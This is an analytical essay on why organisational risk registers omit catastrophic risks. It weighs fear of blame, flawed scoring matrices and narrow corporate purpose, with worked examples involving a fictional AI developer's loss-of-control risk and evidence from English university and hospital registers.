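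A designer who is worried about catastrophes can break the rules on purpose. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) reproduces a US military matrix that rates a catastrophic hazard as high risk even when its chance is "remote". Krisper also repeats Cox's example of the same matrix overrating a larger, less frequent event. It ranks a weekly leak of 10 pounds of fuel above a leak of one ounce five times an hour, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week. So scoring doesn't always favour small, frequent risks, because the direction of the error depends on the bands and colours the designer chose.

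Defenders of matrices usually make modest claims for them. Talbot (2018) says they can be very effective for getting timely results in a workshop, though he accepts they have many limitations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends them early in a project as a "coarse sift", so that staff can examine the most significant safety issues in more detail. That seems sensible for most risks, but it doesn't help with a risk that the sift discards.

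### How a catastrophe drops off the board's list

Suppose the fictional AI developer is worth $50 billion and gives new figures for two risks in its register. It estimates a 90% chance each year of a successful phishing attack, which would cost $1 million, and a 0.1% chance each year of losing control of a model, which it assumes would destroy the company. These figures exclude harm to anyone else. The company uses Cambridge's likelihood bands and its own dollar scale for impact, where losses between $500,000 and $5 million score 3 and losses above $50 million score 5.

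| Entry | Yearly chance | Loss | Score | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, before staff training | 90% | $1 million | 5 × 3 = 15 | $900,000 |
| Phishing, after staff training | 15% | $1 million | 2 × 3 = 6 | $150,000 |
| Loss of control, now | 0.1% | $50 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $50 million |
| Loss of control, with better safeguards | 0.01% | $50 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | $5 million |

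Before training, phishing scores three times as high as loss of control, although its expected loss is less than a fiftieth as large. The matrix ranks the two risks in the wrong order even for an owner who cares only about money. The 0.1% yearly chance of loss of control is invented, but loss of control has the larger expected loss at any yearly chance above about 1 in 56,000.

The scores also misrepresent what the company gains from its spending. Training saves an expected $750,000 a year and takes nine points off the phishing score. Better safeguards save an expected $45 million a year, but the score for loss of control stays at 5 because its likelihood was already in the lowest band. The score would also stay at 5 if the chance rose to 9%, even though the expected loss would then be $4.5 billion a year.

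Now suppose the board asks to see only risks that score 8 or more. A risk with a likelihood below 10% can't score more than 5, so no such risk can reach the board, however much damage it would do. Loss of control is missing whether the company reports inherent or residual scores. Phishing appears on the inherent list at 15 and drops off the residual list only after training has brought it down to 6.

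A different scale would change this. Vatanpour and colleagues used six frequency bands, most of them ten times as wide as the one below, and on their scale a frequency of 0.1% counts as medium. If the developer numbered those bands from 1 to 6, loss of control would score 4 × 5 = 20 and phishing would score 6 × 3 = 18. That ranks the two risks correctly, although the gap between their scores is far too small. People can also overrule the scores. The scoring method therefore filters out a catastrophic risk only when the scale is badly suited to rare events and staff follow it closely.

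Adopting the wider bands could help show whether the scoring scale or concern about blame kept loss of control off the board's list. The old scale was probably responsible if the risk then moved up to the list, but not solely responsible if managers found another reason to leave it out.

### The pull of precedent

Staff who have to describe an event and estimate its likelihood naturally begin with events they know about. Anthony Fitzsimmons, chairman of the consultancy Reputability, wrote in the magazine Board Agenda that his firm had analysed the principal risks in FTSE 100 annual reports and found that companies gave prominence to risks that had already derailed them or their peers. Food companies and retailers listed contamination, manufacturers and retailers listed child labour, and companies of every kind listed cyber-attacks.

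The article gives no counts, and it covers published reports, not internal registers. Fitzsimmons commented on registers separately. In his view few, if any, list deeper weaknesses such as a chief executive who doesn't welcome bad news, because most risk managers lack the skill, "let alone authority", to look for them. The lack of skill fits the idea that honest people miss things, while the lack of authority is closer to Power's concerns about how organisations work. Fear of blame could also explain the attention to past disasters, since a company has little excuse for failing to prevent something that has just happened to a competitor.

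Precedent is often good evidence. A retailer that has suffered a data breach, for example, has learned something about its chances of another. But a company can't have a record of its own destruction, so its experience is least useful for judging the losses that would end it. Hubbard argues more generally in *The Failure of Risk Management* that risk managers should prepare for future disasters as well as react to the latest one.

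### Whether better measurement would help

Hubbard agrees with Cox about risk matrices and concludes that companies should measure risk properly. Hubbard (2024) told a conference that the most popular structured methods make people more confident in their risk management but worsen their judgements. His book proposes quantitative models like those used in insurance and nuclear power. He defines measurement as any observation that reduces uncertainty about a quantity, so even a wide range can be a useful measurement if it is narrower than the range people would have given before.

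Managers often say that their situation is too complicated to model and that they rely on experience. *The Savage and Hubbard Top Ten List of Lame Excuses* replies that a person who judges a risk in their head is already using a model and should find out how good it is. It recommends calibration, which people can practise on questions with known answers. A calibrated person who makes a hundred predictions with 90% confidence gets about ninety right.

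Krisper describes how a company could use such estimates. Staff give a plausible range for each input instead of a score from 1 to 5. A computer then simulates the year many times, drawing different values from the ranges, and plots the chance of losing more than any given amount. The board compares this curve with the losses it is willing to risk. In 10,000 simulated years, the fictional developer would lose control of a model about ten times. If the board had decided to accept only one such loss in 10,000 years, it would see that the risk was ten times too high.

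An estimate of 0.1% a year is hard to check. Even if it were right, the event would happen only about once in a thousand years of operation by similar companies, and practising on other questions may not make someone good at this one. The reasoning behind the number may also be wrong. Schneier (2009), in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, quotes a paper that calls an estimate suspect if it is much smaller than the chance of a flaw in the argument for it. Suppose the head of safety estimates 0.1% but admits a 5% chance that her argument is flawed, in which case the true figure might be 10%. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.6%, which raises the expected loss from $50 million to about $300 million. The economist John Kay (2015) makes a similar objection to financial models in *It’s too risky to rely on financial risk models*, arguing that extreme outcomes usually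 come from events outside the model, and much less often from tiny probabilities within it.

Hubbard warns against "crackpot rigor", the belief that a sophisticated model must be right, and a section of his book describes how modellers justify leaving out the biggest risks as "too uncertain". A quantitative method could therefore filter out catastrophes too. He recommends testing the models and keeping the uncertain risks in them. For the developer, even a rough estimate could be enough to rank the risks, because the company only has to decide whether the chance of losing control is above or below 1 in 56,000.

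Robert Kaplan and Anette Mikes, two business-school professors, put less trust in numbers. They use the term "quantitative enthusiasm" for the belief that a risk department's main job is to identify and measure risks, ideally as statistical distributions. Critics such as the writer Nassim Taleb point out that almost all financial risk models failed to signal the huge losses of the 2007–2008 crisis. Kaplan and Mikes still want companies to use models where past data are a good guide, but to start a discussion, never to replace judgement. During the crisis, for example, Goldman Sachs stopped relying on one of its standard models when losses became far more frequent than the model had predicted, and used daily market valuations to judge its exposure.

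Where there are no good data, Kaplan and Mikes favour scenarios and face-to-face argument. After its failures in 1999, JPL hired a veteran engineer, Gentry Lee, who told project teams to write down everything risky at the start and then make a plan for each item. Teams could therefore list a risk before they knew how to respond to it. Experts challenged the engineers in review meetings, and projects held time and money in reserve. Kaplan and Mikes drew their lessons from seven organisations, most of them chosen because their risk systems had lasted and had support from top managers. The cases show that such methods can work, but not how often they fail elsewhere.

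Kaplan and Mikes also disagree with Carpenter and colleagues about which part of risk management is hardest. They consider identifying risks the lesser challenge because, in the disasters they studied, people usually had warning signs and failed to act on them. That may be true of spacecraft and banks, but it is less reassuring for a new technology, where the warning signs may be difficult to recognise.

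Hubbard would probably replace the developer's 1 × 5 with a range, such as a yearly chance between 0.01% and 2%. He might then split that chance into parts, including the chance that a model gets round its restrictions and the chance that staff fail to notice, and pay for whichever test would narrow the range most. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* finds no single best method, but similarly recommends wider use of structured ways of questioning experts, such as having them revise their estimates after seeing one another's answers.

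Kaplan and Mikes would more likely keep the entry on the board's list whatever its score. They would have the head of safety defend her plan to someone who knows enough to contradict her, work through a scenario in which the monitoring fails, and set aside money for unforeseen problems. The finance scholar René Stulz, whom they quote, warned that risk management without established models "becomes easily embroiled in intra-firm politics". For example, a head of safety who has no number for her risk might lose the argument over next year's budget to a head of security who has one.

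## The view that company registers are right to be narrow

On a third view, company risk registers are right to be narrow. They exist to help run the company, so they should rank losses to the company. A hotel chain can leave out nuclear war without hiding or miscalculating anything, because it is leaving the subject to people who can do something about it.

The main international standard on risk management seems to support this. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) defines risk in its ISO 31000 guidelines as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and says the guidelines are about the risks that organisations face. ISO reviewed and confirmed the guidelines in 2023. Under this definition, every risk is a risk to somebody's objectives. A flood that destroys a village is a risk to the villagers, their insurer and the council that has to rehouse them, but not to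 a software company on another continent.

There are also practical reasons to keep the register short. A board has limited time, and discussing nuclear war might take time from fire safety, which the hotel chain's directors could improve by next month. Governments and specialist bodies usually know more about catastrophes and have legal powers and money that no hotel chain has. If ten thousand companies each had to write a pandemic assessment, most would probably copy the others.

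The same division of labour exists inside companies. In *The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer*, Mikes (2014) followed the risk officers of a Canadian power company and a toy maker, under the pseudonyms Electroworks and Magic Toys. When the toy maker's finance chief asked a colleague to set up risk management, the new risk officer found that other departments already dealt with most of the usual categories. Planning and production handled operational risk, the finance department handled currencies and credit, and insurance covered hazards. He therefore limited his work to strategic risks, so someone who read only his register might wrongly think the company had overlooked hazards such as fire.

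### Which objectives count

ISO's definition leaves the choice of objectives open, so it doesn't by itself make a register narrow. According to a note to the definition, reproduced in ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency, objectives can be of different kinds and apply at different levels. If a company makes the safety of strangers one of its objectives, a threat to them is a risk in ISO's sense even if it would cost the company nothing.

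Electroworks did something like this. Its impact scale, which Mikes reproduces, scores public safety separately from income, reputation and relations with regulators. The top score of 5 applies if the company is at fault for the death or major permanent disability of a member of the public. A loss of more than a quarter of the company's value also scores 5. So the company took harm to outsiders seriously, but an accident that killed one person would get the same public safety score as one that killed ten thousand.

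Kaplan and Mikes think agreement on objectives and values is perhaps the most important part of managing risk. Their example is Merck, which withdrew its best-selling drug Vioxx after a clinical trial linked it to heart problems in patients who took it for more than 18 months. They attribute the decision to Merck's stated principle of putting patients first. They may be right, but a company that expected lawsuits over heart attacks might have done the same.

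The defence therefore works better for some companies than for others. A hotel chain can leave loss of control over AI out of its register without inconsistency, but an AI developer that has made public safety one of its objectives can't use ISO's definition to justify the same omission.

### Reputation as an asset

For many companies, register entries about fines and bad publicity may be accurate, although people who hold the blame view tend to treat them as a symptom of defensiveness. A consultancy has few assets besides laptops, a lease and its clients' trust, so if the clients leave it has almost nothing to sell. If a leaked report drives away half its clients, that loss is as real as a factory's loss from a fire.

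This is why Power conceded that primary and secondary risk can be the same for such a company. He called it "completely rational" for companies with valuable brands to manage their reputations. By this reasoning, an AI developer that lists "reports of unexpected model behaviour damage public trust" in its risk register may be recording one of its largest potential losses, because its customers could move to a competitor within weeks.

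His reservation was about the people inside the company, who can be badly hurt by blame. Suppose a new product would earn the fictional AI developer $20 million, but has a 5% chance of an embarrassing fault that would cost the company $100 million and get the head of product fired. The expected cost of the fault is $5 million, so the company should go ahead. The head of product might reasonably prefer another six months of checks. If she writes "product fault damages reputation" in the register and rates it as severe, she is describing a real danger to the company, but perhaps also protecting herself.

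Reputation is also an uneven guide to harm. It works fairly well when customers can see the damage and trace it to one company, as they can with contaminated food, but badly when the damage is slow or has many contributors, because no single company loses much trust. A company could therefore manage its reputation rationally and still pay little attention to slow or shared harm.

### A reply from the profession

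In 2005 the trade magazine *Risk* published Rowe's *Is risk management dangerous?*, a sponsor's article responding to Power. Rowe dismissed the grumbling of line managers who want to run their units without interference, and the resentment that any newly prominent profession attracts. But Rowe thought Power's critique deserved serious attention, and agreed with most of it.

Rowe accepted Power's account of how hindsight makes experts defensive, and added that whole institutions behaved the same way. His example was the "millennium bug", the fear that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. He said most people close to the systems thought a modest effort would be enough. Companies spent heavily on tests anyway, because an executive who could point to £30 million of spending would be hard to criticise if something failed. When 2000 came, even the places that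 had done little had no major problems.

The last part of that argument relies on hindsight, the habit Rowe was complaining about, and he gives no figures for what the tests prevented. The example also complicates the idea that defensive companies neglect diffuse catastrophes. The millennium bug was a worldwide danger with no close precedent, and on Rowe's account fear of blame made companies do too much about it. However, the bug had a fixed date, constant press coverage and an obvious task to spend money on. Loss of control over AI has had plenty of coverage, but it has no date, and people agree much less about what the task is.

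Rowe also restated the purpose of risk management, which in his view is to help an institution choose its risks consciously and with good information, then make sure that staff stick to the choice. This is close to the narrow view, since success means taking the risks the institution meant to take, whether or not the people who would suffer from them had any say. Rowe rightly saw no conflict between this purpose and Power's complaint, because a register can have a sensible, narrow purpose and still serve it badly if the people who fill it in are afraid.

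### What people use registers for

Critics of risk matrices judge them by whether they rank risks correctly. Several researchers who watched people use these tools found that they were also useful for getting colleagues to talk to one another.

Electroworks first hired four consulting firms, one after another. Each interviewed managers, drew risk maps and charged about a quarter of a million dollars, and the company's risk officer told Mikes that nothing happened afterwards. The officer then began to run workshops. Before each one, his team listed 60 to 70 possible risks and asked the managers who would attend to choose the ten most critical. The workshop discussed the resulting eight to ten risks, and the managers voted anonymously, several times, on each risk's impact, its likelihood and the strength of the existing controls.

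The votes were partly meant to expose disagreement. On a 10,000-litre oil spill, a finance manager might vote 4 because the last clean-up cost $10 million, while an environmental specialist might vote 3 because the damage would stay local. Each could then hear the other's reasons. The company later used the scores in its budget, where engineers ranked their proposals by how much risk each would remove per dollar. The scores may have been crude, but they gave engineers and accountants a common basis for debating how to spend money.

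Neither risk officer behaved as defensively as Power might have expected. The one at Electroworks was also head of internal audit, so he kept the workshop records confidential and separate from his audit work. The one at Magic Toys warned the board, over the finance chief's objections, that the company might miss its sales target, and told managers they were taking too little risk.

Registers can also help when several companies share a project. In *Performing risk and the project*, Jordan, Jørgensen and Mitterhofer (2013) studied risk maps in a Norwegian oil project that involved several organisations. According to Soin and Collier's summary in *Risk and Risk Management in Management Accounting and Control*, the maps helped people in different places settle competing interests, follow the project's progress and feel committed to it. Jordan, Mitterhofer and Jørgensen (2018) argued in *The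 interdiscursive appeal of risk matrices* that matrices appeal to many kinds of user partly because they connect specialist language with everyday language.

These benefits are real, but a map can provide them even when it is wrong. The oil project's maps also helped to build confidence in the project, and people can feel confident in a project that is about to fail. *The Performativity of Risk Management Frameworks and Technologies*, a long-term study of another very large project, found that the project's risk framework and consultants determined which uncertainties counted as risks, and that some uncertainties were dropped after people disagreed about them. A risk tool may make discussion easier partly by removing the subjects that are hardest to discuss.

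After the financial crisis of 2008, Electroworks's risk officer set up separate "black swan workshops" for unlikely events with very large consequences, because these had not normally come up in the ordinary workshops. Directors considered how fast a danger was growing and how well the company could recover from it, and the company used the results in its disaster plans. The ordinary workshops had been running for years by then under a capable and apparently candid risk officer, but a rare event had to compete with dozens of familiar ones for a place in each manager's top ten. A defender of narrow registers could say that everyday risks and catastrophes belong in separate processes, but it took a global crisis for Electroworks to create one for catastrophes.

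It is also unclear how much companies gain from risk management. Kaplan and Mikes, who are sympathetic to the practice, wrote in 2016 that academic studies had yet to confirm whether it adds value. They cited a survey in which fewer than half of senior executives thought their own organisation's programme was effective.

### A narrow remit as a shield

A narrow remit can also protect the person who has it. In *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, Mikes (2011) studied seven banks between 2001 and 2010, partly to test Power's claims about the spread of measurement. At four, risk officers concentrated on what they could measure. The chief risk officer of one of these, Bank A, reported recent trends in expected losses to the board. He thought it was up to the chief executive and the board to consider what would happen if conditions changed drastically.

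Then conditions did change drastically, and Banks A and B lost a great deal of money. Their risk officers could point out that strategy had never been their responsibility. A director at Bank B said that he hadn't even suggested that the board act in advance, "because it's not my job". He blamed a lack of imagination across the whole organisation. Mikes interprets the boundary between measurement and strategy as a way to deflect blame, though it may also have been an honest description of how the bank had divided the work. A narrow register could likewise both deflect blame and honestly reflect how the work is divided.

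The other three banks show that a company can look after its own interests without limiting itself to what it can measure. At Goethebank, the three most senior risk officers regularly discussed the most dangerous things that could happen and reported on them to the board. Meeting schedules there allowed 15 to 30 minutes for quantitative analysis and 45 to 90 minutes for special issues that nobody could quantify. Bank E made loans of nearly a billion dollars each, any one of which could have destroyed it. Its risk officers had to approve each deal, and they asked about politics and changing technology as well as the output of their models.

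The narrow view would predict Bank E's caution, since the danger was to the bank itself. A narrow purpose therefore gives a company no reason to ignore a threat to its own survival just because the threat is hard to score. If a register omits such a threat, the more likely explanations are the scoring method, fear of blame or a mistake.

### Who bears the rest of the loss

The defence is weakest where a company could do far more damage than it could pay for. Suppose, as in the earlier matrix example, that the fictional developer is worth $50 billion and has a 0.1% chance each year of losing control of a model. Suppose that this would cost the world $1 trillion, including the destruction of the company. The expected loss to the world is then $1 billion a year. The company can lose only the $50 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, a twentieth of the total.

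| | To the company | To everyone, including the company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss at a 0.1% chance | $50 million | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss at a 0.01% chance | $5 million | $100 million |
| Yearly benefit of reducing the chance | $45 million | $900 million |

If the safeguards that reduce the chance from 0.1% to 0.01% cost $200 million a year, they are a bad purchase for the company, even though they are an excellent one for the world. A board that turned them down would be using its register correctly. It would make the same decision even if nobody were defensive and its scoring method were perfect.

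The cause is limited liability. In law a company is separate from its owners, and if it owes more than it has, its creditors share whatever is left. The shareholders can lose their shares, but creditors can't take their other property. Few people would invest in a large company without this protection. But it means that once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, making it worse costs the shareholders nothing more. The developer would lose no more in a $100 trillion disaster than in a $50 billion one. The victims might not even receive the $50 billion, because much of a developer's value may come from expected future profits, which would vanish along with the company.

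Some shareholders have wider interests than the company does. A pension fund that owns a small part of the developer probably also owns small parts of hundreds of other companies, and would lose money if a disaster damaged all of them, so it might want the developer to buy the $200 million safeguards. The developer's register wouldn't normally include those wider losses, since it covers only losses to the company.

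Still, limited liability doesn't justify leaving loss of control off a company's register. Even counting only the developer's own losses, the expected losses from loss of control are far larger than those from phishing, so it belongs at the top of a register meant only to protect the company. That narrow purpose can explain why a company spends less on preventing a catastrophe than would be best for the world, but not why a company that believes in the danger would omit it.

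Companies have missed dangers to themselves. Hardy and Maguire, in *Organizing Risk*, recount that TEPCO, the owner of the Fukushima nuclear plant, had not considered a tsunami a significant risk. After the 2011 tsunami, it faced an estimated $120 billion in compensation and decontamination costs, about 2% of Japan's national income. A sensible account of TEPCO's own interests would have included the risk of a tsunami.

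In the financial crisis, the state took on much of the rest. Hardy and Maguire mention that the US government rescued the insurer AIG and committed almost $9 trillion to dealing with the crisis. A company that expects a rescue has even less to lose than its own value. According to Kaplan and Mikes, several of the first banks to sense trouble protected themselves by selling large portfolios of nearly worthless assets to trading partners who didn't yet suspect anything. Each sale would have improved the seller's register without reducing the total risk.

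So the developer can reasonably leave the other $950 million of expected yearly loss out of its register only if somebody else is managing it. The obvious candidates are governments, regulators and insurers, but Power thought that they, among others, were becoming preoccupied with risks to themselves. If the developer leaves the wider harm to a regulator, and the regulator relies on the developer's register to find the important dangers, neither of them is managing that harm.

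A capable regulator would still need the developer's help, because the company's engineers know how its models behave in tests and which safeguards have failed, and the regulator may not. A narrow register is therefore easier to defend if the company has another way to record and share what it knows about harm to outsiders, such as the separate lists of catastrophic risks that some AI developers publish.

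### What each view predicts

All three views could explain why a register has several lines on phishing and fines and none on loss of control, but they differ on what would change the register.

Suppose a regulator promised that nothing the developer wrote in its risk register could be used against the company or its staff. If fear of blame had kept loss of control off the register, the developer should now add it, even if the scoring scale and the liabilities stayed the same. The confidential workshops at Electroworks offered a little of this protection, but nobody compared them with workshops whose records went to the auditors.

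If the scoring method was responsible, the promise would make little difference. The company would need a new template, perhaps with finer likelihood bands for rare events and a way to list risks that have no score. The register's contents should then change even if nobody outside the department reads it.

If the register is narrow because the company's interests are narrow, neither change would do much. Loss of control should get more attention when the company has to bear more of the harm, for example because a new law requires it to hold insurance far above its own value.

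Liability is the hardest of these to use as a test, because a company that is liable for more harm also has more to be blamed for. It should spend more on prevention if the narrow-purpose view is right, but if the blame view is right, it might instead keep more records or make the register entry vaguer in case a court treats it as an admission. Its spending on prevention is therefore better evidence than the number of entries in its register.

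| View | What determines the contents | What would change them |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of blame | What outsiders can punish | Protection for staff who record risks candidly |
| Scoring rules | What staff can measure, whoever reads the register | A new template |
| Narrow purpose | Expected loss to the organisation | Making the organisation bear more of the harm |

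## Evidence from universities and hospitals

Some English universities and hospitals publish their risk registers or show them to researchers and auditors, so outsiders can check what the entries cover. The resulting studies were not designed to compare fear of blame, scoring rules and narrow purpose as explanations for what the registers include, so the evidence for each must come from details the researchers recorded for other reasons.

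### What universities wrote about teaching and research

In 2000 the Higher Education Funding Council for England, which distributed public money to universities, required all of them to introduce risk management. It argued that a university that understood its risks could take more of them. Some universities welcomed the idea, but Cambridge complained that such management strategies were "alien to the character of the University".

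*The Risk University* (Huber, 2011) examined a small set of university risk registers from 2009, all from central administrations. Huber tried to include large and small universities, both elite and non-elite. Cambridge's register listed 16 risks, while some listed more than 50. Huber had helped to develop the theory of risk colonisation, and the study was part of the programme at Power's research centre, so it isn't an independent test of the blame view.

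Huber's main finding was that the registers contained very little about teaching and research themselves. At one elite university, the only entry about learning was "Teaching experience may undermine the market position". Cambridge listed the risk that an unsatisfactory student experience could damage its reputation relative to its competitors. Neither entry mentions that students might learn little.

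Huber traced how a university turned a risk register entry into a list of actions. The university already surveyed its students and looked at factors such as class size, contact with teachers and the number of part-time staff. It also recognised that lecturers were torn between teaching and research, but considered this impossible to resolve. So it recorded smaller problems it could act on, namely too many part-time teachers, too little training and too little use of new technology. The remedies included teaching certificates, small pay rises and more office hours. Huber pointed out that part-time teachers had little power within the university and were easy to persuade. He thought such differences in power shaped the entries more than any wish to manage the university better.

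The research entries were mostly about money and rankings. One university worried that the next national assessment of research, which affects funding, would use a method "not favourable to University". Another expected some league tables to present it unfavourably. The University of Derby was more concerned with research ethics and safety, but Huber found almost nothing in the registers about the research itself going wrong. He described them as having an "empty core", surrounded by many entries about staff, computers and finance.

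Reputational risk appeared often in the registers, which linked it to property management, press statements, student excursions and even a dirty classroom. Huber called it an "all-purpose tool", because almost anything can affect a university's reputation and the administration can usually find some related decision to make. He thought this could reverse risk management, so that a university judged how serious an event was by how prepared it was to respond.

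Huber's own explanation relies only partly on blame, so this supports Power less strongly than it appears to. Nobody can reliably predict which lectures will teach students something or which project will lead to a discovery. An entry needs to name a decision by the administration that would prevent failure, and such a decision is hard to identify in these cases. A candid administrator with nothing to fear could have chosen the same proxies, which is closer to the view that the form determines which risks are entered. The narrow-purpose view can explain the entries about reputation, since a university uses its reputation to attract staff, students and grants.

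Other details favour the view that fear of blame shapes the registers. Their main readers were regulators, and Huber thought that universities listed events beyond their control, such as a recession, mainly to assure regulators and their own members that they were alert to such risks. But he studied documents without watching anyone write them, and he said the registers didn't show who had made the assessments.

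One of his clearer examples is Cambridge, which rated the risk to its estate as low but commented that a longer view would be "less satisfactory", because its central sites needed redevelopment and it had no long-term capital programme. The score covered a shorter period and missed this slow problem. Fear of blame would be an odd explanation for the omission, since the university openly recorded the problem in its comment.

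The registers did include some rare disasters. Derby listed storms and terrorist attacks in its register and assigned them to the highest level of the administration. These events are sudden and easy to describe, unlike a gradual decline in what students learn.

### What auditors found when they counted

Auditors have since looked at more registers, though in less depth. RSM UK's *Higher Education Risk Register Analysis* (2023) sorted 377 risks from the registers of 21 universities and other institutions. Finance was the largest theme, with 58 risks (15%), followed by staffing with 38 (10%) and operations with 35 (9%). The institutions were RSM's clients, RSM chose the categories, and the document also promotes its services.

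Financial risks are easy to quantify, so their first place fits the idea that registers favour quantifiable risks. It also fits the narrow-purpose view, because a university can't teach if it goes bankrupt. Another 80 risks under other themes carried a note that they would hurt the institution's finances, so more than a third of all entries were at least partly about money. But nearly half of the operational risks concerned safeguarding or health and safety, where the harm falls on students and staff.

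Reputation came well down RSM's list of themes, which seems to contradict Huber, but the difference probably comes from the method. RSM filed each risk under one theme, while Huber noticed reputation as a consequence of risks of every kind. RSM's own examples fit his observation, since it filed a cyber-attack, a badly maintained building and poor purchasing under three separate themes but mentioned damage to reputation in each entry.

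The *HE Updates Virtual Brochure* (2025) from Uniac, an audit provider owned by the university sector, covers 22 English university risk registers from the end of the 2023–24 academic year. The registers contained between 7 and 48 risks, with an average of 18, and the number had no evident connection with the size of the university. Universities gave similar scores to well-understood legal and compliance risks but disagreed widely about most others. They were most confident about controlling legal risks and less confident about controlling risks from government policy, the environment and international conflict.

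This partly supports the idea that registers favour defensible risks, because universities evidently found compliance easy to score and believed they had it under control. But that confidence also gave compliance a relatively low residual score. If a board sorts its register by that score, the risks that are easiest to defend will be near the bottom and may not get much of its attention.

Diffuse risks were often missing from the registers. About a third included climate and environmental sustainability, and few mentioned international conflict specifically. Uniac found little recognition of risks from AI, and said that universities had concentrated on stopping students from misusing it in assessed work. A university might reasonably leave climate change to governments, but it can't leave them the risk of its own buildings flooding. Uniac was also surprised that more registers didn't mention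 attempts to steal research, which are a university's own problem.

Student wellbeing appeared on fewer than a fifth of the registers but had one of the highest average scores. Perhaps most universities never considered it for their main register, in which case the scoring scale didn't exclude it. Or they may have scored it lower and left it on a departmental register. The average doesn't show which explanation is right, because it includes only the universities that listed the risk.

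Uniac's *Higher Education Strategic Risk Analysis Report 2025/26* (2026), which covers 20 registers, suggests that Huber's proxies are still in use. Universities described research risk mainly as a failure to win funding or to do well in the next national assessment. They described risks to students in terms of the regulator's conditions, survey results and league tables. Uniac noted that the registers tended not to mention how student life had changed, although 68% of full-time undergraduates now work during term and more of them live at home and commute.

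### The deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital

In 2015 and 2016, unusually many babies died in the neonatal unit of the Countess of Chester Hospital in north-west England. A jury later convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit, of murdering several of them. A public inquiry examined how the hospital responded, including what staff wrote in its risk registers.

According to the Thirlwall Inquiry's *Transcript Opening Statements 11 September 2024* (2024), an entry about the neonatal unit was added to the risk register for the hospital's urgent care division in July 2016. It began, "Potential damage to reputation of the neonatal service and wider Trust", and gave the apparent increase in deaths as the cause. The inquiry's barrister observed that the hospital had described a risk to its reputation, not to the safety of babies.

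This is a clear example of a secondary risk taking the place of a primary one. However, the hospital also had a more senior executive register, for risks that scored above 16, which did record the deaths directly. In the same month, staff added two entries about the unit to it, one of which said that a senior doctor had highlighted an apparent increase in mortality.

The delay may matter more than the wording. A review in February 2016 found that more babies than expected had died in 2015, but this didn't appear in either register until July. The Thirlwall Inquiry also found no record of the consultants' concern that someone was deliberately harming babies, either in the registers or in the minutes of the committee responsible for them. When a midwife in a risk role pointed out that one nurse had been present at most of the deaths, the head of risk urged caution because nothing was proven.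 In her witness statement, the head of risk said she had understood that executives were looking into it and hadn't seen it as an issue for her team. Her response might have been defensive, but it might also have reflected a sincere view of her remit or reluctance to spread an accusation against a colleague.

Fear of blame explains the reputational entry better than the other two views do. The scoring method wasn't an obstacle, because the hospital could count the deaths. A narrow purpose doesn't explain the entry either, since keeping patients safe is central to a hospital's purpose. The inquiry published its final report in September 2026. Ham (2026) reports in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that it criticised senior leaders for acting to protect the hospital's reputation. But that criticism concerned the leaders' behaviour and doesn't establish why someone worded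 the register entry as they did.

It is also a single hospital, and an inquiry examined its registers because something terrible had happened there. Another hospital might have recorded a rise in deaths plainly and dealt with it early, and then no inquiry would have examined its register.

### Investigations with a deadline

The best interview evidence from hospitals is about incident investigations, not risk registers. In *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues (2025) studied the Serious Incident Framework, a national policy that told hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) how to investigate serious harm to patients. It ran from 2010 until a more flexible policy replaced it in 2023. The researchers interviewed 49 staff at six NHS trusts (organisations that run hospitals and other services), three providing acute care and three providing mental health care.

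The framework was supposed to help hospitals learn from their mistakes. It gave them two working days to report an incident, 72 hours to review it and 60 working days to finish most investigations. Staff marked completed items green. One member of a patient safety team recalled the attitude as "it needs to be green as opposed to anything else". Another said inspectors frowned on overdue reports, so the work became about getting them done. She doubted this meant much to patients and families.

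The policy also affected what staff investigated. It required an investigation mainly when a patient had come to serious harm, whether or not there was anything new to learn. One trust reported 44 serious pressure ulcers in a year and had to write a report on each, often naming the same five or six contributing factors. Someone at another trust thought staff had sometimes missed subtler signs, such as a sudden jump in the number of falls on one ward.

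Mesinioti and colleagues, citing Power, concluded that the policy and the regulation around it had created conditions "particularly conducive" to secondary risk management. They drew their themes from the interviews first and had not set out to test Power's theory, which makes their agreement with it somewhat more persuasive.

But there were also simpler causes. Many investigators were doing this on top of a full-time job, and people who are short of time tend to do whatever has a deadline. The rules also required the repetition, so even an investigator with no fear of the regulator would have had to write the forty-fourth report on pressure ulcers. Similarly, a candid manager using a bad risk matrix still gets a bad ranking. The interviews took place while trusts were moving to the new policy, which may have made staff franker about the old one or harsher towards it.

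Risk registers have similar features, including review dates, named owners and colours that inspectors can check. Staff could therefore plausibly work on turning an entry green and lose interest in the danger behind it. The study doesn't show that this happens, or that it causes anyone to leave a risk off the register.

### Evidence that points the other way

Hospital boards still seem to consider patients when they record risks. *Evaluation of risk management practices* compared the top risks that boards recorded at 34 English hospitals with the problems found by the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims. Most of the boards' top risks concerned quality and performance. Clinical risks included delays to treatment and missed targets in accident and emergency departments. Others involved staffing, financial deficits and failure to comply with requirements.

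If boards were writing mainly to satisfy outsiders, their priorities should have followed the authority's findings closely, but the study found only a slight influence. This counts against a strong version of the blame view, though not decisively, because boards may have been more worried about other outsiders. A missed emergency target is also both kinds of risk, because a patient who waits ten hours may get worse and the hospital's managers will have to explain the figures.

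Kaya, Ward and Clarkson (2018) were more critical of hospitals in *A framework to support risk assessment in hospitals*. Summarising earlier research, they wrote that staff could treat registers as bureaucratic data collection and that organisations could ignore risks to patient safety. They thought many of the problems came from the basics of risk assessment, such as how to express and analyse a risk, and proposed better guidance. They didn't attribute the problems to blame.

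To design that guidance, Kaya and colleagues interviewed 12 staff and studied documents from 100 hospitals, along with 35 standards from other industries. One of their 23 requirements was that staff should look for unforeseen risks as well as known ones. The only source they listed for it was an outside standard, so it apparently didn't come from the hospitals' own policies or the interviews. If a hospital's instructions don't mention unfamiliar dangers, staff can omit those dangers without any defensive motive.

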